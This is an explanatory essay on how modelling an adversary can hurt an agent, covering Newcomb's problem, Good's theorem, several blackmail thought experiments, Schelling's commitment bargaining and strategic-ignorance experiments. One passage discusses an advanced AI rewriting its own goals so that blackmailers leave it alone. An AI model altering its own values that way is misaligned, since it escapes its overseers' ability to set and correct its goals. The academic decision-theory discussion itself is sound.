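# When modelling a hypothetical adversary makes an agent vulnerable

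## How a model of an adversary can become a weakness

An adversary model is an agent's internal description of what an opponent wants, can do and will do, whether or not the opponent exists. A chess player has one, and so does a bank that limits cash withdrawals or a general staff planning for a war that may never happen. People build such models to protect themselves, and they usually work. In some situations, though, having the model harms the agent, who would have done better never to have thought about the opponent. Economists, philosophers, psychologists, security engineers and historians of intelligence have each found such cases, mostly without reading one another's work.

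A shopkeeper in a district with an extortion problem is known for thinking hard about extortionists, and pays them whenever that is cheaper than the damage they threaten. When a man demands $300 and hints that he will break a window that would cost $900 to replace, the shopkeeper pays. The calculation is correct, but extortionists can do it too before they set out, so they target this shop. They leave the shop next door alone because its owner is too stubborn to calculate and has never paid anybody, so breaking that window would bring them only a risk of arrest.

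The man's remark is a threat, which is a declared or foreseen intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. The extortionist is also a predictor, meaning he forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. He forecasts the shopkeeper's policy, the rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation. Paying $300 to save $900 is sensible as a single act, but paying whenever it is cheaper is an expensive policy. The shopkeeper might escape the threat with a commitment, a binding restriction an agent places on its own later choices. For instance, he could give control of the till to a partner abroad who refuses all such payments. Like everyone else, the shopkeeper is a bounded agent, with limited computation, memory and foresight, whereas much of the theory describes agents without those limits.

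### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Newcomb's problem, the best-known puzzle about predictors, involves no adversary. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has already left when the agent chooses between taking box B alone and taking both boxes.

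Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best causal effects. Nothing a causal decision theorist does now can change what is in box B. If p is the probability that it is full, taking box B alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. So she takes both. The predictor could follow this reasoning too, so she typically finds box B empty and gets $1,000.

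Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. Given that one takes only box B, the box is 99% likely to be full, so the act is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes only box B.

Functional decision theory (FDT) gives the same answer for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. A good predictor has something like a working copy of the agent's reasoning in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. If the agent's procedure outputs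 "one box" today, the predictor's copy almost certainly did so yesterday, so the comparison is again between $990,000 and $11,000.

EDT and FDT recommend different actions where there is a correlation but no predictor. Suppose that smoking were harmless, and that a lesion caused both lung cancer and a love of smoking. Under the standard form of EDT, one should refrain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Under CDT and FDT, one should smoke if one enjoys it, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning and abstaining would not remove it.

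Defenders of CDT reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds only to what people will do, not how they decide, so anyone can collect the million by predictably taking one box. Their own theory requires a map of everything in the world that depends on the output of the agent's procedure, and they acknowledge that nobody has a general method for drawing one. This is a problem for a bounded agent facing a stranger, because she first has to work out whether the stranger has a model of her or is only guessing. The answer matters a great deal if the stranger is a blackmailer.

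### Good's theorem on the value of information

The statistician I. J. Good gave a respectable argument in 1967 that thinking about an opponent can never hurt. He considered an agent who maximizes expected utility (the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability) and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. He showed that if she can make a free observation before choosing, looking first is at least as good, in expectation, as choosing straight away, and strictly better unless a single act would be best whatever she saw. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related one in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved Good's result independently in 1954.

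In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow illustrate the theorem with a horse-racing bet that wins or loses $1. Suppose the bettor gives the horse an even chance, so betting and staying out are both worth nothing on average. A tipster then offers her a free forecast. Say she thinks a favourable and an unfavourable tip are equally likely, and would put the horse's chances at 80% after a favourable tip and 20% after an unfavourable one. If she bets only after a favourable tip, she gains an average of 60 cents half the time, so listening is worth 30 cents. If she thinks the tipster knows nothing, listening leaves her no better or worse off.

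The general proof needs little more than this. Write H for the hypotheses, E for the possible results of the observation, and u for the utility of each act under each hypothesis, with i, j and k numbering the hypotheses, the acts and the results. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each result separately, while on the right she must pick one act for all the results. When choosing separately, she can still pick the same act every time, so the left side is never smaller than the right.

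The shopkeeper does worse than the neighbour, which needs explaining because a forecast of an opponent's behaviour looks like such an observation. The shopkeeper can work out what the extortionist will do and ignore the answer if it is no use.

### Three assumptions that fail

Good's proof concerns a single ideal reasoner in an environment that does not react to her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions: the agent's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about, her later choices must fit her earlier plans, and her probabilities must be mathematically well behaved. According to the paper, the guarantee fails in games where her acts do alter those probabilities.

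When there is an adversary, the trouble usually begins because other people react to what you know, or to what they expect you to find out. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives an example. You must take either a black box or a white one, and you may first look out of the window, for free, to see whether it is raining. The weather has no bearing on the boxes. But if a reliable predictor foresaw that you would look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white. If she foresaw that you would not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black. You think each forecast equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, for an average of $1. If you look, you become confident that she foresaw it, and you take the black box. Judged beforehand by CDT, looking is worth only 50 cents, half a dollar less than not looking, because under CDT your looking cannot change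 the even chance that the black box is empty.

EDT has a similar difficulty. Schwarz points out that an evidential decision theorist in Newcomb's problem should turn down an offer to peek into the opaque box if the predictor has taken the offer into account. Yudkowsky and Soares note that in a version with two transparent boxes, such an agent would pay for a blindfold. They hold that an agent following FDT never gives information a negative value, because she always acts as she would have committed herself to act. This is an advantage in theory, but in practice it protects her only as far as her opponents can tell that she reasons this way, and opponents who know a shopkeeper only by reputation can tell this less reliably than a predictor with 99% accuracy.

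Whether information can harm an agent depends a good deal on whether she can ignore it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) deals with cautious agents who use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its lowest expected value across that range. For them, free information never has negative value if they can ignore it, but it can if they must act on it. The calculating shopkeeper is legally free to ignore the result of the calculation, but the extortionists are betting that the shopkeeper won't.

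The second assumption to fail is the theorem's assumption that thinking is "free", which Ahmed and Salow explain as taking no money or time and forgoing no opportunity. Modelling an opponent is seldom free in this sense, especially one who is also modelling you, because each further layer of "she expects me to expect" requires another calculation. These calculations take up attention that a bounded agent could have used for something else.

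Third, Good's theorem guarantees an improvement only as measured by the agent's prior, the probabilities she gives to hypotheses before she sees the evidence. Ahmed and Salow remark that a tip may mislead. Suppose the bettor's tipster is secretly paid by a bookmaker, and the horse wins only 20% of the time after a favourable tip. She still expects to gain 30 cents by listening, but on average she loses 30 cents. The theorem does not protect an agent who starts with a bad prior, and a clever adversary has good reason to want her to have one.

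### Four routes to harm

With these assumptions gone, an adversary model can hurt its owner in four ways.

- Incentives: the model makes a threat profitable, as when extortionists seek out the one shopkeeper in the street who will do the sums and pay.
- Beliefs: the model shifts the agent's probabilities, as when someone whose friend walks past without waving decides that the friend is plotting something.
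- Resources: defence crowds out other aims, as when the shopkeeper spends so much on shutters and guards that there is no money left for stock.
- Provocation: precautions alarm a real opponent, as when a state that fears invasion moves troops to the border and its neighbour, seeing them arrive, calls up the reserves.

All four differ from simply being wrong about an opponent. A shopkeeper who bars the front door against burglars who come over the roof has a false model, but the burglars would have come anyway, and a better model would solve his problem. A better model of extortionists would not rid a shopkeeper of his reputation for paying them. Guards posted against a real thief may still cost more than the thief would have taken. A neighbouring state may be as hostile as anyone feared and still have kept its forces at home if the troops sent to face it had stayed home too.

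The route through beliefs is the closest to ordinary error. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) uses the unreturned wave as an illustration and tests the idea on simulated players. In its game, a sender repeatedly offers a receiver a share of a sum of money, and if the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The players differed in how many layers of "what does the other think I think" they could handle. Between well-matched players, the extra depth was useful. A sender that modelled its partner could pass itself off as a random sender, so that the receiver gave up trying to influence the offers, and a deeper receiver could be reasonably sceptical of such tricks. Against a much simpler sender, the deep receiver mistook straightforward offers for malicious ones and lost money, but only when it believed that the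 sender's actions were intentional. These are computer simulations, and the link to clinical paranoia is a hypothesis. They still illustrate how this route differs from an ordinary error, which more evidence would normally correct. Someone who suspects a cunning deceiver expects friendly behaviour as part of the deception, so seeing it does little to change their mind.

### When the model is accurate

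*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games without modelling error. One player can give up some of its payoff to run a perfect simulation of the other, and so learn exactly what the other will do.

Simulation often helps both sides. In one example, Alice considers entrusting $100,000 to a company's AI assistant. If the company is honest, each side gains $25,000. If it cheats, it takes $150,000, including her savings. Without simulation, she expects the company to cheat, so she keeps her money at home. If she can pay $7,000 to test the assistant beforehand, there is a new equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In this equilibrium, she tests five times in six and the company cheats only 7% of the time. On average, Alice is $16,250 better off than if she kept the money at home, and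 the company is $25,000 better off.

A small change in the payoffs reverses the result. Each cell in the game below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column plays L | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays U | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays D | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player does better with L whatever the row player does, so the row player answers with D and gets 2. If the row player can simulate the column player for free, it can see the column player's choice in advance. The column player works out that a row player who has looked will answer L with D, which leaves the column player 1, and R with U, which leaves it 2. So the column player chooses R, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2, even though its prediction is perfect. The old outcome survives as a second equilibrium, but small mistakes can upset it, and it would disappear if someone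 paid the row player to simulate.

Being able to simulate a partner can even leave both sides worse off. In another of their games, two partners can start a business worth 100 to each. One of them then locks the profits behind a four-letter password. The other could steal the money by guessing it, but a wrong guess means jail, so nobody guesses and the business goes ahead. If simulation takes little effort, the would-be thief could read the password off the simulated partner. The partner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so both miss out on the 100 and the thief never gets to use the perfect model.

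Kovařík and colleagues assume throughout that a player who has looked always plays the best reply to what they have seen. The harm in the table depends on that assumption. If the column player were sure that the row player would answer R with D, even though this would hurt them both, the column player would expect 0 from R and 1 from L, and would go back to L.

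## Blackmailers who predict whether you will pay

The extortionists in the shopkeeper's street use reputation to judge who will pay, which is a rough guide. Decision theorists have studied a purer form of the problem, in which the blackmailer predicts whether the victim will pay before making any demand and is almost never wrong.

### Mechanical blackmail

In the case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. She wants the money but would rather not incriminate herself, so she starts the program if and only if she predicts that he will pay. Her predictions are perfect. The program sends the victim a letter when it starts, and one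 morning he receives it.

A causal decision theorist pays, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying indicates a small loss and refusing indicates a huge one. The blackmailer can follow both arguments, so she knows she can safely blackmail either agent. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse.

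A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, even while he is reading the letter. He considers how each possible output of his decision procedure on seeing such a letter would affect the blackmailer's forecast, which depends on the same procedure. If the output is "pay", she foresees it and starts the program, and he loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she foresees that and leaves him alone, so refusing is better.

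*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an earlier version with larger sums. An AI system has grown rich by trading stocks, and a researcher who can predict its behaviour writes a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the system and the researcher at least $150 million each, and the system can prevent it only by paying her $100 million within a day.

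### How accurate the forecast must be

With a perfect predictor, a victim who refuses never receives a letter, so his resolve costs him nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. Someone whose policy is to pay always gets the letter and loses $1,000. Someone whose policy is to refuse gets it 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, an average of $900. Refusing is still cheaper, but only just, and at any error rate above 0.1% a functional decision theorist pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which he would pay. This looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110.)

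In that version no payer ever escapes. Suppose instead that the forecast is right with probability p, whichever kind of victim she is studying. Call the demand D and the loss L. A payer gets the letter when she is right about him, so his policy costs pD on average. A refuser gets it when she is wrong, which costs him (1 − p)L. Refusing is the cheaper policy when

(1 − p)L < pD, that is, when p > L / (L + D).

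In mechanical blackmail, refusing loses less on average than paying only if the blackmailer predicts correctly more than 1,000,000 / 1,001,000 of the time, or about 99.9%. Newcomb's predictor, who is right 99% of the time, would fall short of that. Against a blackmailer with 99% accuracy, payers lose $990 on average and refusers lose $10,000. In Newcomb's problem, the same calculation favours taking only box B as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The thresholds differ because a mistaken blackmailer costs a refuser a thousand times what a payer hands over.

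The threshold depends only on the ratio of the loss to the demand. The shopkeeper who could pay $300 to save a $900 window should refuse if the extortionists judge people correctly more than 75% of the time, and the trading system should refuse at anything above 60%. When the demand is small and the threatened loss is enormous, refusing is better only if the extortionists are almost always right.

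A blackmailer may be better at spotting payers than refusers, or the reverse. If payers receive threats with probability a and refusers with probability b, refusing is cheaper when b/a < D/L. In mechanical blackmail, this means refusers must be threatened less than a thousandth as often as payers. If a blackmailer threatens everybody without predicting who will pay, a and b are equal, and paying is always cheaper because the demand is smaller than the loss.

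A blackmailer with a poor forecast may have no reason to make threats. In mechanical blackmail she gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he refuses, so she expects to profit only when she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. If she starts out thinking that he is equally likely to pay or refuse, a forecast less accurate than that cannot make her sure enough. Real extortionists, however, usually risk much less than their victims do, so a less accurate forecast may be enough for them. A blackmailer may also know that nearly everyone pays. If 9,999 people in 10,000 do, she can threaten them all without predicting what any individual will do and still make an average of about $900 per person. The one person who refuses is threatened too, and loses $1,000,000.

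It also matters what the blackmailer bases her prediction on. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens modelling another agent's decision function to judging that agent by reputation. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor can do well with much less information. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, she need only know where somebody comes from. On the most natural reading of FDT, MacAskill argues, such a forecast is a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion. A functional decision theorist should then pay a blackmailer who chose her victims by accent, because his accent would be the same whatever he decided and so his resolve to refuse would not deter her.

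### XOR blackmail

The second case in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper involves no threat in the strict sense, because nobody intends to harm anyone. A homeowner has heard a rumour that his house has termites, which would cost him $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what he would do on receiving a certain letter. In the letter she asks for $1,000 and explains that she has sent it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: either he has no termites and will pay, or he has termites and will not. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

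An evidential decision theorist pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying would mean that the house is sound and refusing would mean that it is infested. But whether the house had termites was settled before the predictor wrote the letter. Suppose 1% of such houses are infested and the predictor is perfect. The two policies then compare as follows.

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average cost |
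|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $10,000 |

The policy of paying costs $990 more and prevents no infestations. It changes only which homeowners hear from the predictor. The waste is far greater in Soares and Fallenstein's original version. Their trading system assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal at a company it has invested in. The scandal would cost the system $150 million, and the honest researcher asks for $100 million. The risk of a scandal costs the system $600,000 on average, and a policy of paying adds $99.6 million.

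Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. The causal decision theorist refuses because paying now cannot affect whether the house has termites. The functional decision theorist accepts that his decision procedure affects whether the letter comes, but that procedure does not affect whether the house has termites either. Refusing saves him $1,000 whenever the house is sound.

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an exchange published on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, an anonymous critic raised a natural objection. Refusing may be the best strategy at the outset, the critic said, but once the letter has come, paying seems better, since someone who receives the letter and pays cannot have termites. Soares replied that paying is "just burning $1000" at either time. He added, correctly, that the case does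 not need a perfect predictor. If the blackmailer predicts correctly 99% of the time and 1% of houses are infested, an evidential decision theorist who has received the letter sees a 50% chance of termites if he refuses and about one in ten thousand if he pays, so he still pays.

Defenders of EDT usually answer the smoking case by saying that a smoker who can already feel the craving learns nothing more about the lesion from lighting up. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this answer does not work for the homeowner, who pays even if he knows himself perfectly. The charge that evidential decision theorists "manage the news" goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who based it on Newcomb's problem. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) hold that Lewis was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, since FDT and other rivals to EDT also favour taking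 one box. XOR blackmail is a better example, because FDT and EDT disagree about whether to pay.

### Retro blackmail

An AI system that can rewrite its own code can make a commitment without anyone else's help. If it follows CDT and expects mechanical blackmail, it can modify itself to refuse before the blackmailer makes her forecast. Soares and Fallenstein devised retro blackmail to show that this remedy can fail.

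The researcher now has a copy of the trading system's original source code. As before, the virus would do $150 million in damage to each side, and she demands $100 million. She will release it only if she is confident of payment. The system learns all this before she decides, and it can modify itself so that it would refuse. The researcher knows this and allows for it in her forecast.

The system, following CDT, does not patch itself. The researcher is working from the original code, so nothing the system does now can causally affect her conclusion. If she concludes that it will refuse, no virus is coming and the patch is useless. If she concludes that it will pay, the virus is coming, and a patched system will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. But the researcher can work out from the code that the system will reason this way, so she releases the virus and collects the money. Soares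 and Fallenstein estimate that the system might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the patch.

Under EDT, the system should accept the patch if it gets the chance in time, because accepting would be good news about what the researcher will find in the code. If the virus is already out, the system pays, as it does in mechanical blackmail.

Soares and Fallenstein recommend making the system an updateless agent, one that follows the policy that looked best before it received its present information. This defeats mechanical blackmail even if the system judges policies by their causal effects. To defeat retro blackmail, the system must also assume that the researcher's copy will reach the same conclusion it does, since the copy predates every choice the system makes. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, has both features. A system that follows it installs the patch because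 it reasons that the researcher will foresee this from the original code and will not deploy the virus.

### Schwarz's objections

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and explained his objections to the theory in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone with a ruinous secret who can keep it safe by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting whether the victim will pay. The victim is certain never to face blackmail again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. The victim is already being blackmailed, so being left alone "isn't on the table", even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

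MacAskill's critique gives a starker case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions put the bomb there because she expected you to go right, and she left a note explaining this. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your example. Under FDT you should take the left box, because an agent who goes left almost always finds it empty and saves $100. MacAskill holds that when you know exactly what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the better outcome, and that any plausible decision theory must respect this.

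Schwarz next objects to the claim that functional decision theorists end up richer. They do if one counts everyone, including those whom blackmailers leave alone, but among people who have received a letter, causal decision theorists do far better, because they lose $1 and keep their secret. Schwarz would rather compare the theories across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose, and he thinks selfish causal decision theorists generally do better there. He adds that somebody might punish people for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair, because they call a problem fair only if the outcome depends solely on what the agent does or would do in that problem. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz suspects that any definition that gave them the result they want would have FDT built into it.

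Schwarz's more technical objection is to FDT's use of impossible suppositions. FDT's output for a given problem is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If that output is "refuse", a functional decision theorist must suppose a mathematical falsehood in order to consider paying. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so she could derive both that the blackmailer will start the program and that the blackmailer won't. Schwarz knows of no good model for reasoning from such suppositions, and he wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares need them. An agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays, which may be false but is not impossible.

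Soares answers, in the exchange on MIRI's blog, that every deterministic agent has to imagine acts it won't perform, so every decision theory requires imagining impossibilities and the only dispute is over which ones. Schwarz rejects the comparison. He says that a causal decision theorist who considers paying imagines a world where her decision function outputs "pay", and that such a world is possible.

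Schwarz has the stronger technical case so far. Soares and Levinstein concede in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017) that FDT needs a full theory of such suppositions and that none exists. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) formally defines FDT as a version of CDT that selects a decision rule instead of an act and uses logical instead of physical causation. But applying that definition would still require something like a formal theory of logical causality. This hardly matters in the textbook cases, because their writers stipulate that the forecast depends on the agent's reasoning.

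### Judging policies in advance

The main reply to Schwarz is that one should judge a policy before knowing which situation will come up, as one judges insurance. Insuring a house is sensible even if the house never burns down. Similarly, a refuser who receives a letter by mistake has had bad luck with a good policy. With an error rate of 0.09%, the policy saves $100 on average but carries a one in 1,111 chance of losing $1 million.

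Schwarz agrees that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT, and that an engineer could have good reason to build such an agent. But he denies that this makes it rational to refuse to pay once the blackmail letter has arrived. MacAskill similarly argues that one can evaluate acts, agents, or decision procedures, and that Yudkowsky and Soares move between them when they say that FDT gets the most utility. The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* would settle the dispute by treating FDT as a theory of what to commit oneself to, so that it no longer competes with CDT and EDT.

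The insurance comparison has a weakness. A householder signs the policy before the fire and the insurer holds her to it, but the victim in Schwarz's example is bound only by her own belief that she ought to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a functional decision theorist needs no contract. But if the blackmailer could not tell beforehand that she was one, her willingness to refuse never protected her from blackmail, and refusing now exposes her secret.

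Outside these stipulated cases, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Schwarz had to assume that the victim would never face blackmail again. Most victims cannot be sure of that, and blackmailers who have been paid once often come back for more. A causal decision theorist then has an ordinary reason to refuse, because refusing now causes fewer demands later.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) attack CDT without appealing to policies. They describe a single choice in which an agent who follows CDT willingly takes an expected loss, then extend it to a series of choices that leaves the agent certain to lose. If they are right, CDT has trouble even when one judges it act by act, as Schwarz wants to.

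A causal decision theorist may also be able to reach the policy of refusing. If the blackmailer predicts by running a detailed simulation of the victim, a victim reading the letter cannot be sure that he is not the simulation. If he is, his refusal will cause the blackmailer to leave the real victim alone, which is a good causal reason to refuse if he cares what happens to the real victim. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines whether beliefs about "which one I am" can always bring CDT into line with the policy that is best in advance. They cannot always do so when a slight change in the agent's policy can make the predictor's behaviour jump, as it can with a blackmailer who acts only when her confidence passes a certain level. The paper proves that in at least one problem with such a jump, the best policy is out of reach for any theory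 that gives some weight to being an exact copy and none to being in a situation that never arises.

### Pride and revenge

Schwarz's remedy is to leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. Suppose the victim is proud and would rather be ruined, and ruin the blackmailer too, than give in. He then prefers to refuse, so under CDT he should. A blackmailer who knows this will look for someone else. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have protected people in this way, and he would likewise design an agent for a world like ours to be a causal decision theorist who cares about others.

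*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) applies the idea to artificial agents. An advanced AI system could publicly change its own goals so that it would consider giving in to blackmail very bad, and blackmailers who believed the change was real would probably leave it alone.

Pride makes a victim refuse to pay only if it is strong enough. In mechanical blackmail, avoiding the humiliation of paying must be worth more than $999,000 to the victim, the difference between the loss and the demand. Pride also makes a victim refuse regardless of how well the blackmailer predicts. A functional decision theorist pays a blackmailer whose forecasts are poor, because a policy of refusing her does worse on average, but a proud victim still refuses and takes the loss. And an agent that lacks pride cannot always acquire it when the need arises. The trading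 system in retro blackmail would refuse to be given pride for the same reason that it refuses the patch, so its designers would have had to put pride into the original code.

### Threats and ordinary offers

An agent that refuses threats must be able to tell a threat from an offer. As the paper on self-modifying AI notes, blackmail is hard to define, and an agent that hates giving in to it may still want to bribe some enemies into becoming allies.

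One test for telling a threat from an offer is whether carrying out the harm would leave the party making the demand worse off. A baker who will not hand over a loaf without payment loses nothing by keeping it, so he is making an offer. The mechanical blackmailer loses $1,000,000 when her program runs, so she is making a threat. But by this test, a creditor who is owed $500 and says she will sue, although a lawsuit would cost her $2,000, is also making a threat. So is a union that says its members will strike, since strikers lose their wages. An employer who refused every such demand could not negotiate with a union.

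Judging policies in advance suggests a better test, which compares paying with how the other party would have treated you if they had known from the start that you would never pay. The mechanical blackmailer would have left you alone, which is better than losing $1,000, so you should refuse. The baker would have kept the bread, which is worse for you than buying it. The creditor would never have lent you the money, so if the loan was worth having on its terms, you should repay it, even though her lawsuit makes no financial sense. The union is a harder case because the employer may not know whether its members would have dropped the claim, gone on strike anyway, or found other jobs.

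This test depends on the other party's motives, which they can hide. Suppose a factory upstream offers to stop dumping waste in the river if the town pays for a filter. If the factory dumps because dumping is cheap, it would do the same to a town that never paid, and the filter may be a bargain. If the owner started dumping only to get money from the town, a town known for refusing would have had a clean river. The town sees the same waste and the same invoice in both cases. An extortionist can likewise present his $300 demand as a premium for window insurance. To classify it correctly, the shopkeeper has to know what the man does to shops that never buy it.

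## When it pays not to know what an opponent has committed to

A commitment, like a threat, influences only the people who learn of it. An extortionist who cannot find the shopkeeper can still break his window, but he cannot demand $300 from him, so breaking it would earn him nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer who is never at home, and that a kidnapper can expect no ransom if he cannot reach the family.

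In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer wants a house for $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay up to $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. A seller who sees the contract can take $16,000 or keep the house. But she could have bet beforehand, in a similar way, that she wouldn't accept less than $19,000. If both can bind themselves freely, whoever does so first gets the better price.

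Suppose now that the buyer and seller bargain by letter, and that an offer binds its author once signed. If each signs a tough offer before the other's arrives, there is no sale. Schelling gives the advantage here to a party who cannot receive messages, provided the other side knows it. If the buyer cannot receive letters, the seller's offer cannot make him back down. She would gain nothing from a tough offer, and the only way to prevent a deadlock is for her not to make one.

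A victim has to be out of reach before the threatener commits. Being out of town does not help once a messenger has left with a threat that the threatener cannot withdraw. A victim who is unable to comply should likewise make this known in advance, as some trucking firms did with signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and locks. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance or disbelief might be the best defence, since it is more convincing than pretence. But if the threatener is not convinced and commits anyway, both sides lose.

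### A game in which looking costs 24

Ignorance can help even when nobody makes a threat, as in this version of a card game used by Auster and Dana. A dealer draws a card from a shuffled pack. Ann guesses aloud whether it is red or black, and then Ben does the same. If only one of them is right, that player wins 50. If both are right, each wins 1. A wrong guess wins nothing.

When neither has seen the card, Ben names whichever colour Ann did not, because this gives him an even chance of winning 50. Ann has the same chance, so each expects 25. Now suppose Ann has looked at the card and Ben knows it. Naming the true colour is best for her whatever he does. Ben works this out, so he copies her and they get 1 each.

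If Ann could look in secret, Ben would still name the other colour, and she would win 50 every time. Seeing the card loses her 24 only because Ben knows she has seen it.

### Experiments on strategic ignorance

Economists use the term strategic ignorance for choosing not to learn something because others would behave worse if one knew it. Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people discover its value for themselves. They recruited 254 people at the University of Copenhagen to play 15 rounds of a bargaining game with changing partners. In each round, two players each demanded a share of 100 points. If the demands added up to 100 or less, both got what they had asked for, and otherwise both got nothing. In the main versions of the game, the second mover committed beforehand to either seeing or not seeing the first mover's demand before making their own.

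In theory, a first mover who knows that the second mover will look can demand 99, because the second mover would rather take 1 than nothing. If the first mover knows that the second will not look, neither can force the other to accept a small share, and an even split is the obvious choice. But if the first mover cannot find out whether the second will look, refusing to look does not affect the first demand and only makes incompatible demands more likely.

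When the choice was public, fewer than 40% of second movers refused to look in the first round, but over 85% refused by the end. When the choice was private, an average of about 82% looked across all rounds. The table gives the average results in points.

| Second mover's choice | First mover's demand | First mover's earnings | Second mover's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, did not look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
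| Public, looked | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| Private, did not look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Private, looked | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

Second movers who did not look asked for about half in both versions. In the public version, first movers usually asked for half as well. In the private version, first movers had no reason to do so, so the demands often clashed and both players got nothing.

The players chose whether to look, so those who looked may have differed from the others in other ways. But second movers in a separate group, who always saw the first demand, earned only 34.6 on average, still far below 46.3. Looking reduced people's earnings much less than it should have in theory, because pride often led them to turn down greedy demands at their own expense. This gave them some of the protection that others got from not knowing the demand. In that separate group, 70% of second movers rejected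 a demand for 80.

*Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2011) examined a different kind of ignorance, in which a proposer does not know what her offer is worth to the responder. The 592 participants in Cologne each played once. One offer always earned the proposer €6 if the responder accepted it. A random draw decided whether that offer was also good for the responder or left him with only €1. The responder always knew the result of the draw, and if he refused the offer, neither player earned anything.

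When the proposer also knew, 69% of responders were willing to accept the €1, compared with 94% when both sides knew that she could not have known. Each group had only 16 responders. Responders were probably more willing in the second case because people resent a mean offer less when the proposer did not know it was mean.

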